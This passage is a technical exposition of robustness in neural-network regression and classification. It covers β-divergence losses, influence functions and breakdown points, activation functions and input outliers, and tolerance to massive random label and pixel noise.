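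A stationary point can also be a bad solution. If b starts at a million and σ stays at 3.7, b does not move, because the outlier's residual is zero and the good responses are too far away to contribute to the gradient. Updating σ fixes this example, because with b at a million the loss is lowest at a σ of about 1.15 million, where the nine good responses contribute again. Updating σ would not help if four of the ten responses were exactly a million, because the loss would then fall as σ shrank. The results on influence and breakdown that follow describe the global minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

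### The influence function

To measure influence, Ghosh and Jana leave the inputs alone and move a small share of the response distribution at one training input xᵢ to a single value t. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the rate at which the parameters change. For normal noise, it simplifies to

σ(1+β)^(3/2) × s·exp(−βs²/2) × (JᵀJ)⁺∇f(xᵢ; θ), with s = (t − f(xᵢ; θ))/σ.

J is the matrix whose rows are the parameter gradients at the n training inputs, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when some parameters are redundant. When they are redundant, the weights can move in directions that leave the fitted values unchanged to first order, so the influence on the weights is not unique, although the influence on the predictions is unique at every training input.

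This expression has the form derived earlier for any loss, and the bad response t appears only in the middle factor. Under least squares (β = 0), this factor is s, which grows without limit as t moves away. For any β > 0, the factor is bounded and tends to zero as t moves away.

The factor (1+β)^(3/2), however, increases the influence. It equals 1.84 for β = 0.5, so a response one standard deviation from the fit has an influence of 1.84 × 0.78 = 1.43 units, compared with 1 under least squares. The loss also weakens the pull of the good examples, so they resist a moderate error less.

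The product of the factors before the matrix has a maximum of σ(1+β)^(3/2)/√(eβ), where e is 2.718. This maximum is 2.21σ for β = 0.1, 1.58σ for β = 0.5 and 1.72σ for β = 1, and it is smallest at β = 0.5. Raising β above 0.5 makes the influence of distant responses fade sooner but increases the worst-case influence. For the median of normal data, the corresponding figure is 1.25σ.

The last factor depends on the network. Multiplying it by the parameter gradient at an input x converts influence on the weights into influence on the prediction at x. At x = xᵢ, the result is the leverage from the straight-line fit, computed with parameter gradients instead of inputs, and it lies between 0 and 1 for every activation function. With β = 0.5, a bad response can therefore move the fitted value at its own input at a rate of at most 1.58σ, even in a ReLU network.

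### ReLU and noise with exponential tails

The derivation of Theorem 4.1 differentiates the network twice with respect to its weights, which is impossible at a ReLU kink. Ghosh and Jana therefore replace ReLU with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(ma))/m, where m > 0. Setting m = 1 gives softplus. The function differs from ReLU by at most ln(2)/m, which is 0.69 for m = 1 and 0.0069 for m = 100. At a = 0.1, where ReLU has slope 1, its slope is 0.52 for m = 1, 0.73 for m = 10 and 0.99995 for m = 100.

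Theorem 4.1 gives the influence function of each smooth network. Theorem 4.2 defines the ReLU network's influence function as the limit of these as m grows. The formula is the same, with slopes of 0 and 1 in the parameter gradient. The smooth networks must approach the ReLU network uniformly over all permitted weights, so the weights must be bounded, because an output weight multiplies the gap between the two activation functions.

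The same formulas show when maximum likelihood (β = 0) is already robust in this local sense. At β = 0, the pull is minus the derivative of the log of the noise density. For normal noise, this is s. For Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides, it is a constant with the sign of s, and maximum likelihood uses the absolute loss. By Corollary 4.1.3, the influence of a bad response on the network is bounded at β = 0 exactly when the noise density has exponential tails. Logistic noise has such tails, and so does the density that corresponds to Huber's loss, since it is normal in the middle and exponential further out. By this criterion, changing from squared to absolute or Huber loss is enough when only the responses are bad.

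This does not extend to the noise scale σ. At β = 0, a bad response has unbounded influence on the estimate of σ for every density that Ghosh and Jana allow. For Laplace noise, the maximum-likelihood estimate is proportional to the mean absolute residual, which a single residual can make arbitrarily large.

### The 50% breakdown theorem

Ghosh and Jana use a form of functional breakdown in which the fit breaks down if the fitted values at the training inputs or σ become infinite. At every input, a share ε of the response distribution comes from a bad source, which moves to infinity as an index m grows. Each bad source must have a density, the probability it gives to any bounded interval must go to zero, and it must not shrink to a single point as it moves. Normal distributions with a fixed spread and a mean that goes to infinity meet these conditions, and so does a uniform distribution between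 m and m + 1. By Theorem 5.1, the breakdown point under such contamination is 1/2 for 0 < β ≤ 1 and zero for β = 0.

The breakdown point of zero is correct for normal noise. If outliers at a distance m make up a share ε of the responses, either the fitted values shift by about εm, or the residuals become so large that σ goes to infinity. The zero is less serious for Laplace noise, because a single bias then settles at the median, and only the estimated σ diverges as long as fewer than half of the responses are bad.

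The proof for β > 0 compares two candidates for the minimum. Suppose the fitted function goes to infinity while fewer than half of the responses are bad. The good responses are then too far from it to add anything to its score. Ghosh and Jana argue that the outliers add nothing either, which leaves only positive terms in the loss. At the true function, the good responses still count, and the bracket in the loss becomes

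(1/√(1+β)) · [1 − (1−ε)(1+β)/β].

This is negative whenever ε is below 1/(1+β), which is at least 1/2 for β up to 1. For example, with β = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the square bracket is 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8. When the expression is negative, the true function has the lower loss, so the diverging function cannot be the minimum.

The weak step is the claim that the outliers add nothing to the score of a diverging fit, because a fit can diverge by following the outliers. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, β is 0.5, and 40% of the responses at every input come from a normal distribution centred m above the true function, with standard deviation 0.1. This contamination meets all the stated conditions. If the network fits the true function, the lowest loss is −0.671, at σ = 1.25, leaving out the constant 1/β and a common factor. If the network adds m to its output bias, it passes through the middle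 of the outliers, and the loss at σ = 0.18 is lower, at −0.708. This holds for every large m, so the fit with the lowest loss follows the outliers as m goes to infinity. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and for β = 0.5 the breakdown point is at most 40%.

Tight clusters do this because σ shrinks around them. If a share ε of the responses coincide and the fit passes through them, the bracket tends to 1/√(1+β) − ε(1+β)/β as σ falls. Once ε exceeds β/(1+β)^(3/2), this limit is negative and shrinking σ lowers the loss without limit. The threshold is 8.7% for β = 0.1, 27% for β = 0.5 and 35% for β = 1. *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator* (Jana, Roy and colleagues, 2025) quotes a matching formula from the 1998 paper for jointly estimating the mean and standard deviation of normal data.

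The higher the floor under σ, the more identical outliers the fit can tolerate. With β = 0.5 and 30% identical outliers, the fit follows them only if σ can fall below about 0.8% of the noise's standard deviation. With 40%, it follows them if σ can fall to a third of that standard deviation. If σ is fixed at its true value, the fit follows identical outliers only when they make up at least 45% of the responses.

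The 50% figure does hold for some kinds of contamination. If the outliers are normal and at least as widely spread as the noise, the same comparison of losses favours the true function for every ε below 1/2. Jana and colleagues, whose method the proof borrows, explicitly limit how much a diverging fit can overlap with the outliers. The condition holds, for example, when the outliers' density is no more concentrated than that of the diverging fit, as measured by the integral of the density to the power 1 + β. Under this condition, they prove a breakdown point of at least β/(1+β), which is 9% for β = 0.1, 33% for β = 0.5 and 50% for β = 1.

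These bounds do not shrink as the number of inputs or weights grows, which Roy and colleagues stress as an advantage over classical estimators with a limit of 1/(p+1). A limit of that form would give a network with thousands of weights almost no protection.

### Data sets with one response per input

The theorems assume idealised data, in which every input has a distribution of responses and more than half of each distribution is good. A real data set usually has one response per input, which is either good or bad.

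If a network has enough parameters to fit every response, the global minimum of the β-divergence loss therefore fits the outliers too, as Huber's does. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 10% of the responses are distant outliers and β is 0.5. Leaving out the same constants as before, the loss at the true function is about −4.4. If the network fits every response exactly, outliers included, and σ falls to the floor of 0.001, the loss is about −69. Ghosh and Jana rule this out by studying the idealised data, although one of the networks in their simulations has 2,011 parameters for 200 observations.

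Even one spare ReLU node can be enough for a network to fit an outlier. In the earlier case with 100 examples, where the outlier is at input 2 and all other inputs are negative, a node can be active at the outlier alone. Using that node to fit the outlier raises the total score by one unit without worsening the fit to the other examples, so the function that minimizes the loss passes through the outlier however far away it is.

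A penalty on large weights changes this for the β-divergence loss, though it did not for Huber's loss, because only the β-divergence loss is bounded. With σ = 1, β = 0.5 and the same penalty strength of 0.001, fitting the outlier lowers the loss by at most 0.019, while the penalty rises by 0.0005 for each unit of distance. Beyond a distance of about 38, the penalty for fitting the outlier exceeds the reduction in loss, so the weights at the minimum stop growing.

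Gradient descent would probably not fit the outlier even at a shorter distance. If a network already fits the good examples and the outlier is 20 standard deviations away, its pull is below 10⁻⁴², and the weights do not move towards it. The redescending pull can protect a trained network when the global minimum is a poor fit. That protection depends on where training starts and on σ at the time, and none of the theorems covers it.

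### What the theorems require of the network

The results hold for almost any activation function, but they require other assumptions. The network must be able to represent the true function, and the noise must have the assumed density apart from the contamination. Ghosh and Jana also assume that two sets of weights produce the same function only if a known symmetry connects them, such as swapping two hidden nodes or doubling the input weights and bias of a ReLU node while halving its output weight.

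Ordinary networks violate this assumption at some weights. If a node's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the function. If two nodes have identical input weights and biases, only the sum of their output weights matters. The assumption holds only if one excludes such weights, and it poorly describes a network with more nodes than the true function needs. The conclusions about fitted values depend less on this assumption than the conclusions about weights do.

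The most important restriction is that both theorems place the contamination in the responses and take the inputs as given. By Corollary 4.1.2, the influence also stays bounded across all inputs if the parameter gradient does. To guarantee a bounded gradient, Ghosh and Jana limit the weights and inputs to bounded regions, which excludes extreme inputs by assumption. Without such limits, the parameter gradient of a ReLU network can grow with the input, and the choice of activation function matters again.

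In the earlier straight-line fit with the input outlier (100, 5), whether the β-divergence loss favours the correct line depends on σ. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the flat least-squares line has a total score of 4.06, because it passes close to the outlier and within 1.5 of every good point. The correct line y = x fits four points exactly and misses the fifth, so it scores 4. A higher score means a lower loss, so the loss favours the wrong line. With σ = 0.5 the scores are 2.81 and 4, and the loss favours the correct line. If training also estimates σ, the correct line has a much lower loss, because four of the five points lie exactly on it and the loss keeps falling as σ shrinks towards its lower limit.

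## The case for bounded activation functions

Bounded activations such as the logistic function and tanh limit the leverage of extreme inputs on a node with one input. An extreme input acts through the parameter gradient, and the slope of these functions approaches zero far from the origin, so an input loses its leverage as it goes to infinity. With two or more inputs, however, some extreme inputs keep the node's weighted sum in the range where the slope is not close to zero, and they gain leverage much as they would with ReLU. No activation function protects against bad response values.

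### Input outliers in the first training step

Werner gives a condition under which a single input outlier causes breakdown (Proposition 3.3). Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum of a node in the first hidden layer. The gradient for the node's weight on input xⱼ is then xⱼδ. If δ shrinks more slowly than 1/xⱼ as the input grows, or does not shrink at all, the gradient grows without limit, and so does the first update of that weight. The breakdown point is then 1/n. One corrupted cell is enough, so with p input columns the cell-wise breakdown point is 1/(np).

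A network with one ReLU node starts as f(x) = max(x, 0) and has 100 training examples, one of which has input 1,000 and response 0. With the squared loss and a step size of 0.1, this outlier changes both the input and output weights by 0.001 × (−1,000) × 1,000 = −1,000 in the first step. Both weights go from 1 to −999, and the prediction at the ordinary input −1 goes from 0 to about −997,000. If the node is logistic and starts from the same weights, the network's prediction at the outlier is 1. The outlier then changes the output weight and output bias by −0.001 each and leaves the input weight unchanged.

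An outlier does not always affect a ReLU node. Werner considers a network with one input and two hidden ReLU nodes, and lets the outlier's input go to plus infinity. A node with a negative input weight is inactive there, so the outlier contributes nothing to its gradient. The other examples may still turn that weight positive later in training, and the outlier then affects the node's gradient. In a wide ReLU layer, at least one node is likely to be active at the outlier. If the initial weights are positive or negative with equal probability, the chance that every node is inactive is 1/4 for two nodes and about 0.1% for ten. Werner says only that bounded activations may limit the effect of input contamination.

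The proposition covers updates proportional to the gradient, which excludes sign-based methods. It also counts a temporary excursion of the weights as breakdown.

### One node with one input

For a single node the comparison can be exact. Let f(x) = b + vσ(wx + c), with a = wx + c. For a ReLU node on its active side, the derivatives for b, v, c and w are 1, wx + c, v and vx, so the entries for v and w grow in proportion to x. For a logistic node the entries for b, v and c are at most 1, 1 and abs(v)/4 in size. To bound the entry for w, which is vσ′(a)x, substitute x = (a − c)/w, which turns it into (v/w)·σ′(a)(a − c). The largest value of abs(aσ′(a)) is about 0.224, so the entry is at most

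abs(v/w) · (0.224 + abs(c)/4).

This is finite for any nonzero w, but it can be large. With w = 0.01, v = 1 and c = 0, the entry reaches 22 at x = 154, because a node with a small weight levels off only at very large inputs.

Saturation can reduce an outlier's leverage. Consider the network f(x) = 2 + 1.5σ(1 + x), which Ghosh and Jana use as an illustration, with a logistic node and 50 evenly spaced inputs from −10 to 20. Suppose we add an example with an input of a million. Its parameter gradient is practically the same as that of the ordinary inputs above 5 or so, because the node's output is practically 1 for all of them. The outlier therefore shares its influence on this flat part of the function with more than 25 good examples, and its leverage under the squared loss is only about 3%. With a ReLU node instead, its leverage is almost 100%.

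Several variants of ReLU also have bounded outputs. Hammad (2024), in *Deep Learning Activation Functions*, lists the bounded ReLU, the bounded leaky ReLU and hard tanh, and counts unbounded output among ReLU's limitations. The bounded ReLU has slope 1 between zero and a cap, and is flat elsewhere. Its gradient therefore stays bounded in x for a nonzero w, as the logistic node's does. The drawback is saturation, since the gradient is zero where the function is flat. Hammad says ReLU had become the most widely used activation by 2017 because it eases the vanishing gradients that make deep logistic and tanh networks hard to train.

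### Variational networks

Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017), in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, compared tanh and ReLU in Bayesian neural networks, which give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Variational inference approximates these distributions with simple ones, here independent normal distributions, and chooses their means and widths to fit the data while staying close to a prior. The paper's robust version replaces the log-likelihood with a β-divergence or the closely related γ-divergence.

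They derived the influence of one bad example on the means of the weights in a regression network. Under ordinary inference with normal noise, a response outlier has unbounded influence whether the activation is linear, ReLU or tanh. An input outlier has bounded influence with tanh, but its influence may be unbounded with a linear activation or ReLU. With the β- or γ-divergence, they report bounded influence for both kinds of outlier and all three activations. For two-class classification with the logistic loss, the results for input outliers are the same, and a wrong label always has bounded influence.

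Tanh and ReLU networks differ under ordinary inference because of both the residual and the gradient of the prediction. If the input x grows while the response stays fixed, the tanh network's prediction stays bounded, and so does its residual. The ReLU network's prediction grows with x, so its residual grows along with the gradient, and under the squared loss their product grows like x².

Futami and colleagues then computed the influence numerically for networks with two hidden layers of 20 nodes each. They took one training example from a power-plant data set with four inputs, moved its first input further and further out, and calculated the effect on the log-likelihood of a test point. With ReLU and ordinary inference, the effect grew without limit. With tanh it stayed bounded, but it did not fall to zero even when they used the β-divergence with β = 0.1. They suggest that a saturated node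 passes ±1 to the next layer, a value that ordinary inputs also produce, so the loss does not downweight the example much. The logistic example showed the same plateau. A bounded activation can therefore reduce how much a loss that weights examples by their residuals discounts an extreme input.

In their calculations, wrong responses affected ReLU less than tanh. For a two-class data set with 14 inputs, they calculated how much flipping one training label changes the average test log-likelihood. Under ordinary inference, the change was −0.0017 for ReLU and −0.0023 for tanh. With β = 0.1, it was −0.00003 for ReLU and −0.00035 for tanh.

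Their benchmark tests used only ReLU networks, so they compare losses but not activation functions. They contaminated training inputs and responses with large, normally distributed noise. On a concrete-strength data set with 20% outliers, the root mean squared prediction error rose from 8.87 to 16.8 under ordinary inference, and from 7.58 to 8.15 with the β-divergence.

### Extreme inputs that do not saturate a node

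A bounded node levels off only when its weighted sum becomes large, and two inputs can both become extreme while that sum stays the same.

Suppose a node takes the difference between two temperature sensors, with weights 1 and −1, no bias and an output weight of 1. The sensors read 21 and 20 degrees Celsius, so the weighted sum is 1. A file later merged into the data records both temperatures in kelvin, which adds 273 to each reading. The inputs are now 294 and 293, but the weighted sum is still 1 because the input has moved at right angles to the weight vector. The table gives the derivative of the network's output with respect to the first weight.

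| Recorded inputs | Weighted sum | Logistic | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 20 (both correct) | 1 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 21 |
| 294 and 20 (first in kelvin) | 274 | 0 | 0 | 294 |
| 21 and 293 (second in kelvin) | −272 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 294 and 293 (both in kelvin) | 1 | 58 | 123 | 294 |

When only one sensor is wrong, the logistic and tanh nodes saturate and the derivative vanishes. When both are wrong by the same amount, the derivative grows in proportion to the error for all three activations. In that case the prediction does not change, so if the response is ordinary, the residual is too, and a redescending loss keeps the example at nearly full weight.

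Errors in a random direction seldom have this effect. For an outlier at distance 1,000 in a uniformly random direction, the chance that this node's weighted sum stays between −3 and 3 is about 0.14%. Errors in a column that the node does not use are a bigger problem. If an input has zero weight, an error in it does not change the weighted sum, but the derivative with respect to that weight is still vσ′(a) times the corrupted value. Cell-wise contamination affects such columns as often as any others.

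Werner's condition for breakdown can therefore hold for bounded activations too. Suppose an outlier has inputs 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 and a response one unit above the logistic node's prediction, and training uses the squared loss with 100 examples and a step size of 0.1. The first step adds about 197 to both weights. At the ordinary inputs 21 and 20, the weighted sum is now about 8,000, so the node outputs 1 for all the good examples. Those examples then contribute zero gradient to its input weights, and ordinary gradient steps cannot undo the change. Werner mentions this possibility for later layers, where large first-layer weights push the nodes into nearly flat regions and stop further updates.

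Futami and colleagues' proof does not cover this case. The proof holds the weights fixed, treats the input as a single number, and shows that x/cosh²(wx + c), the factor for tanh, tends to zero as x grows. This requires a nonzero w, and for vector inputs it fails when the input is at right angles to the weight vector. Their conclusion about tanh still holds for variational inference, because the influence is an average over the distribution of the weights. If each input weight has standard deviation s, the weighted sum at an input of length ‖x‖ has a standard deviation of at least s‖x‖ across draws of the weights. Only a share of draws proportional to 1/(s‖x‖) leaves the node unsaturated, which cancels the growth of the gradient with ‖x‖. The average of σ′(a)‖x‖ is then at most 0.8/s, whatever the direction of the input.

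This bound is 8 for s = 0.1 and 800 for s = 0.001, so it weakens as more data narrow the distributions. Ordinary training yields a single set of weights, which corresponds to s = 0 and gives no bound.

### Extreme inputs with plausible responses

The claim that a redescending loss makes ReLU safe against input outliers is also incomplete. Futami and colleagues keep the response fixed while the input grows, so the ReLU network's residual grows too and the loss gives the example little weight. If the response moves with the prediction, the residual stays small, so the loss doesn't reduce the example's weight.

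Suppose a ReLU network computes f(x) = max(x, 0), the noise has standard deviation 1, and a bad example lies at (x, x + 1). The residual is 1 for every positive x. The example's pull on the prediction is then 0.78 under the β-divergence loss with β = 0.5, and 0.91 under Tukey's loss with k = 4.685. The derivatives of f with respect to the two weights are both x, so under the β-divergence loss the example contributes 7.8 to the gradient for each weight at x = 10 and 780 at x = 1,000. The influence function of a ReLU network with a single fixed set of weights is therefore unbounded under either loss. In the variational version, averaging over the weights limits the influence in this example too, because most draws of the weights miss the response by a wide margin when x is large.

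The table shows how the largest entry of a bad example's contribution grows, for a network with one node and fixed nonzero weights.

| Bad example | Activation | Squared loss | Huber's loss | Redescending loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input grows, response fixed | ReLU, active side | like x² | like x | tends to zero |
| Input grows, response fixed | logistic or tanh, one input | bounded | bounded | bounded |
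| Input grows, response stays near the fit | ReLU, active side | like x | like x | like x |
| Input grows, response stays near the fit | logistic or tanh, one input | bounded | bounded | bounded |
| Input grows at right angles to the weights, response near the fit | any of them, if the node is active | like x | like x | like x |
| Ordinary input, response y grows | any of them | like y | bounded | tends to zero |

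In the last row the activation makes no difference, because a bad response moves the output bias whatever the activation.

### Unbounded influence with a high breakdown point

Unbounded influence sounds disastrous, but in linear regression it is compatible with a breakdown point of 50%. A straight line through the origin shows why. Suppose the good inputs have a mean square of 1, and a share ε of the data lies at input x with responses a distance d above the true line. Least squares then moves the slope by

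εdx / ((1 − ε) + εx²).

For a fixed x and a vanishing ε, the shift is about εdx, so the influence function dx grows without limit as x does. For a fixed ε, however, the shift peaks at x = √((1 − ε)/ε), where it equals (d/2)·√(ε/(1 − ε)), and then declines, because the line needs only a tiny rotation to reach the response of a very distant bad input.

With ε = 1%, the worst shift is 0.05d, at an input of about 10. With ε = 0.01%, it is 0.005d, at an input of about 100. Reducing the contamination a hundredfold therefore reduces the worst shift only tenfold. The worst shift per unit of contamination grows without limit as ε shrinks, which is what an unbounded influence function means here.

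Least squares still breaks down, because d can be arbitrarily large. A redescending loss gives distant responses no influence, so only moderate values of d have any effect. The shift stays finite until there are enough bad points that a line through them has the lower loss.

*On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression* (Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler, 2007) gives formulas for the largest error that contaminating a given share of the data can cause. For Rousseeuw's least median of squares, with normal inputs and normal noise of unit variance, the formula gives the following values.

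| Contaminated share | Worst error in the slope | Error divided by share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.022 | 216 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 22 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 6.5 | 16 |
| 50% | infinite | infinite |

When a small share of the training data is corrupted, the worst error is proportional to the square root of that share. Berrendero and colleagues describe this as the usual rate for regression estimates based on residuals, provided the inputs are not too heavy-tailed. The worst error remains finite for corrupted shares up to 50%.

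High-breakdown estimates can be inefficient on clean data. The S-estimate chooses the line with the smallest robust measure of residual spread. With Tukey's loss and a 50% breakdown point, it has only 28.7% efficiency, so it needs about 3.5 times as much clean normal data as least squares for the same precision. Tuning it for 95% efficiency lowers its breakdown point to 12%. The MM-estimate achieves both a 50% breakdown point and 95% efficiency by working in two stages. It first computes an S-estimate with a tight threshold (k = 1.56) and keeps only its estimate of the noise scale. It then minimises Tukey's loss with k = 4.68, holding that scale fixed. However, its worst error is larger than that of the initial S-estimate.

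*Robust location estimation with missing data* (2010) reports that Fasano, Maronna, Sued and Yohai extended MM-estimates to nonlinear regression, where the breakdown point no longer has a simple formula. A regression network is a nonlinear regression model, so the 50% breakdown point does not automatically apply to it.

These results concern the final estimate, but an extreme input can also disturb training. In the ReLU example with input 1,000, suppose the bad example is one of 100 and the step size is 0.1. Leaving out the constant factors of the loss, one step with β = 0.5 raises both weights from 1 to 1.78. The fitted slope becomes 3.2, and the prediction at the outlier overshoots its response by more than 2,000. The loss then gives the outlier practically no weight, and good examples on the active side can draw the slope back towards 1. This still counts as breakdown under Werner's definition,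 because a larger input would have moved the weights further.

### Clipping inputs and weighting examples

The most direct remedy is to limit the inputs before training. If every input lies within fixed limits, the parameter gradient at any given weights is bounded in all directions for all the activations discussed here. Ghosh and Jana's influence bound also extends across inputs under this condition.

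The clipping limits must also resist outliers. In the five-point example with the input outlier (100, 5), the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 44. The outlier is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so clipping at three standard deviations would not change it. The median is 3, and the median distance from it, multiplied by 1.4826, is 1.48. Clipping at three times this value above the median sets the upper limit at 7.45 and changes the outlier to (7.45, 5). Least squares then gives a slope of 0.61, compared with 0.026 without clipping and 1 for the correct line.

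Clipping also distorts valid extreme points. If the fifth point were (100, 100), which lies on y = x, clipping would turn it into (7.45, 100) and create a response outlier. A bounded or redescending loss can limit that damage, so clipping works better when combined with one.

The alternative is to keep the inputs but give less weight to examples whose inputs are extreme, as the Mallows estimator does in linear regression. With fixed weights, the parameter gradient of a ReLU, logistic or tanh network grows no faster than ‖x‖, so multiplying an example's contribution by min{1, B/‖x‖}, for some constant B, cancels that growth. With Huber's loss or a redescending one, the example's influence is then bounded, even if its input is at right angles to a node's weights. However, bounded influence does not guarantee a high breakdown point. In linear regression, the breakdown point of estimators of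 this type is at most 1/(p + 1).

Weighting whole examples also works poorly when contamination is cell-wise, because a small share of corrupted cells can spoil most of the rows. Clipping each column separately changes only the extreme cells in each row.

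## The case that ordinary networks already tolerate heavy random corruption

The arguments so far concern bad examples placed where they do the most damage. Many real errors are closer to random, and random errors partly cancel out. Ordinary ReLU networks can learn to classify images when about nine in ten training labels are wrong, or when random values have replaced three quarters of the pixels in every training image. These experiments are consistent with the earlier results because none of them contains an extreme response or input. Theory explains part of this tolerance, but the proofs cover much lower error rates or narrower conditions than the experiments.

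### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every true label in an image data set with a random one and trained several standard networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels easily, but their accuracy on test images was no better than chance because the labels had no connection to the images.

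A network that can fit any labels can also fit wrong ones, which is a concern for robustness. But Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show what happens when some correct labels remain, because it removed every trace of the true labels and left nothing to learn. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) also reports that networks which perfectly fit the same random labels still differ substantially on new images, so memorising the training labels doesn't fully determine a network's other predictions.

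### A hundred random labels for each correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept the correctly labelled images and, for each one, added α examples with labels drawn uniformly from all the classes. Earlier studies had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so the number of correct labels fell as the noise rose. Adding examples let Rolnick and colleagues separate the effects of losing correct labels and gaining random ones, and they found that losing correct labels does more harm.

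| Data set | Network | Random labels per correct one (α) | Share of all labels that are wrong | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 101-layer residual | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 18-layer residual | 5 | 83% | 70% |

The ImageNet figure counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest outputs. The share of wrong labels is a little lower than α suggests because a random label is sometimes right. Larger networks were more robust. On MNIST with α = 100, a network without hidden layers reached only 40% accuracy.

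The noisy examples were mostly copies of the same images, so one digit could appear 101 times with different labels. To check whether this repetition mattered, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 correctly labelled digits and drew the noisy examples either from those 2,500 or from the rest of MNIST. The results were essentially identical. Because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, they could test at most 23 random labels per correct one.

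Noisy images from outside the data set did less harm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell about half as much when the noisy images were photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, and did not fall at all when they were random pixels.

### Counting the votes

With ten classes and 100 random labels for each correct one, each class receives 10 random labels on average. The right class therefore gets about 11 of the 101 labels, and each wrong class gets about 10.

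For a single image, this lead is too small to be useful, because the number of random votes for a class has a standard deviation of 3. The right class gets the most votes for only about one image in six. But a network that treats similar images alike pools their votes. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit. If the network pooled all of them, the right class would have 66,000 votes and each wrong class 60,000, and the standard deviation of the difference would be only about 350.

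The same arithmetic predicts how much data a network needs. For a pool of m images, the expected lead is m votes and its standard deviation is √(0.2αm). To keep the lead at the same number of standard deviations, m must grow in proportion to α. On MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with α = 10, and about 10,000 with α = 50. Across all their noise levels, the number needed rose slightly faster than in proportion to α.

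The median breaks down when half the values are bad, because the bad values can all lie on one side. Networks can tolerate more than 50% random label corruption because the wrong labels are split among several classes. With nine wrong classes, the correct label has to be more common than each wrong label but doesn't need a majority. Adding classes spreads the wrong labels more thinly. In the ImageNet experiment, the correct label is about 200 times as common as any other.

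Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a matching limit in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If every label is wrong with the same probability and all the wrong classes are equally likely, the right class is still the most common label as long as that probability is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. Below it, and with unlimited data, consistent networks, whose estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, reach the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve.

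Tolerance also depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. With α = 20 on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues biased the random labels towards particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. They stress that their noise is not adversarial. Errors that all favour the same wrong class can outnumber the correct labels at much lower noise rates.

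### What random labels do to the gradient

Classification networks usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the given label. The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit (an output before the softmax) lies between −1 and 1. A wrong label therefore has a bounded effect on the gradient at the logits, as a response outlier has on the gradient at the prediction under Huber's loss.

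Suppose a network starts by giving each of ten classes a probability of 10%. Each label then pulls the output for its own class up by 0.9 and every other output down by 0.1. If 100 random labels accompany one correct label, the random labels give each class an average of ten upward pulls of 0.9 and ninety downward pulls of 0.1, which cancel. Only the correct label's effect remains, and averaging over all 101 examples reduces its upward pull on the right class from 0.9 to about 0.009.

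Rolnick and colleagues conclude that, in large batches, random labels shrink the gradient without changing its direction. This is exactly true only while the network gives every class the same probability. As the network becomes more confident, the random labels push its predictions back toward equal probabilities. In this example, the loss is lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. The network still predicts the right class, but with very low confidence.

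The effects of random labels cancel only partly in small batches. With α = 100, a batch of 128 examples contains on average 1.3 labels that are certain to be correct. Rolnick and colleagues varied the batch size from 32 to 256 and found that networks trained with larger batches tolerated more label noise. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy then did not fall as α rose.

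Noisier gradients also call for smaller steps, and the best learning rate fell as the noise rose. The reported accuracies use the best of several learning rates at each noise level, but choosing that rate would be harder with only noisy data. Rolnick and colleagues note that evaluation still requires a test set checked by experts.

### Wrong pixels with correct labels

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, studied the opposite case, in which every label is correct and the inputs are corrupt. Their replacement noise changes each pixel to a random value with probability p, independently of the others. Their additive noise replaces the image with 1 − p times the image plus p times random noise. In both cases, none of the image remains at p = 1.

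Replacement noise is cell-wise contamination at an extreme rate. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel were replaced independently with probability p = 1%, only about 0.04% of the images would stay intact.

In the main experiment, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 128 nodes, using the cross-entropy loss and replacement noise. They trained for 20 epochs on 54,210 images from each of three data sets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (characters from classical Japanese texts). They repeated this 100 times at each level of p, with new noise each time, and tested on clean images. At p = 0.75, when a person can hardly recognise the images, accuracy was about 80–90% on MNIST and 70–80% on the other two. At p = 0.8, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three. It fell to the chance level of 10% only as p approached 1.

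In a further experiment on MNIST, the test images were also corrupted. Accuracy was highest when the training images were about as corrupt as the test images. Training with p = 0.65 gave the best average accuracy over all levels of test corruption, so it suits cases where that level is unknown.

The random pixel values in these experiments came from the same range as the real ones, 0 to 1, so no image had the leverage of an extreme input, to which ReLU networks are vulnerable. The experiments show that ReLU networks tolerate large numbers of ordinary-sized errors, but they do not test the effect of a single enormous one.

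### How a very wide network comes to compare class averages

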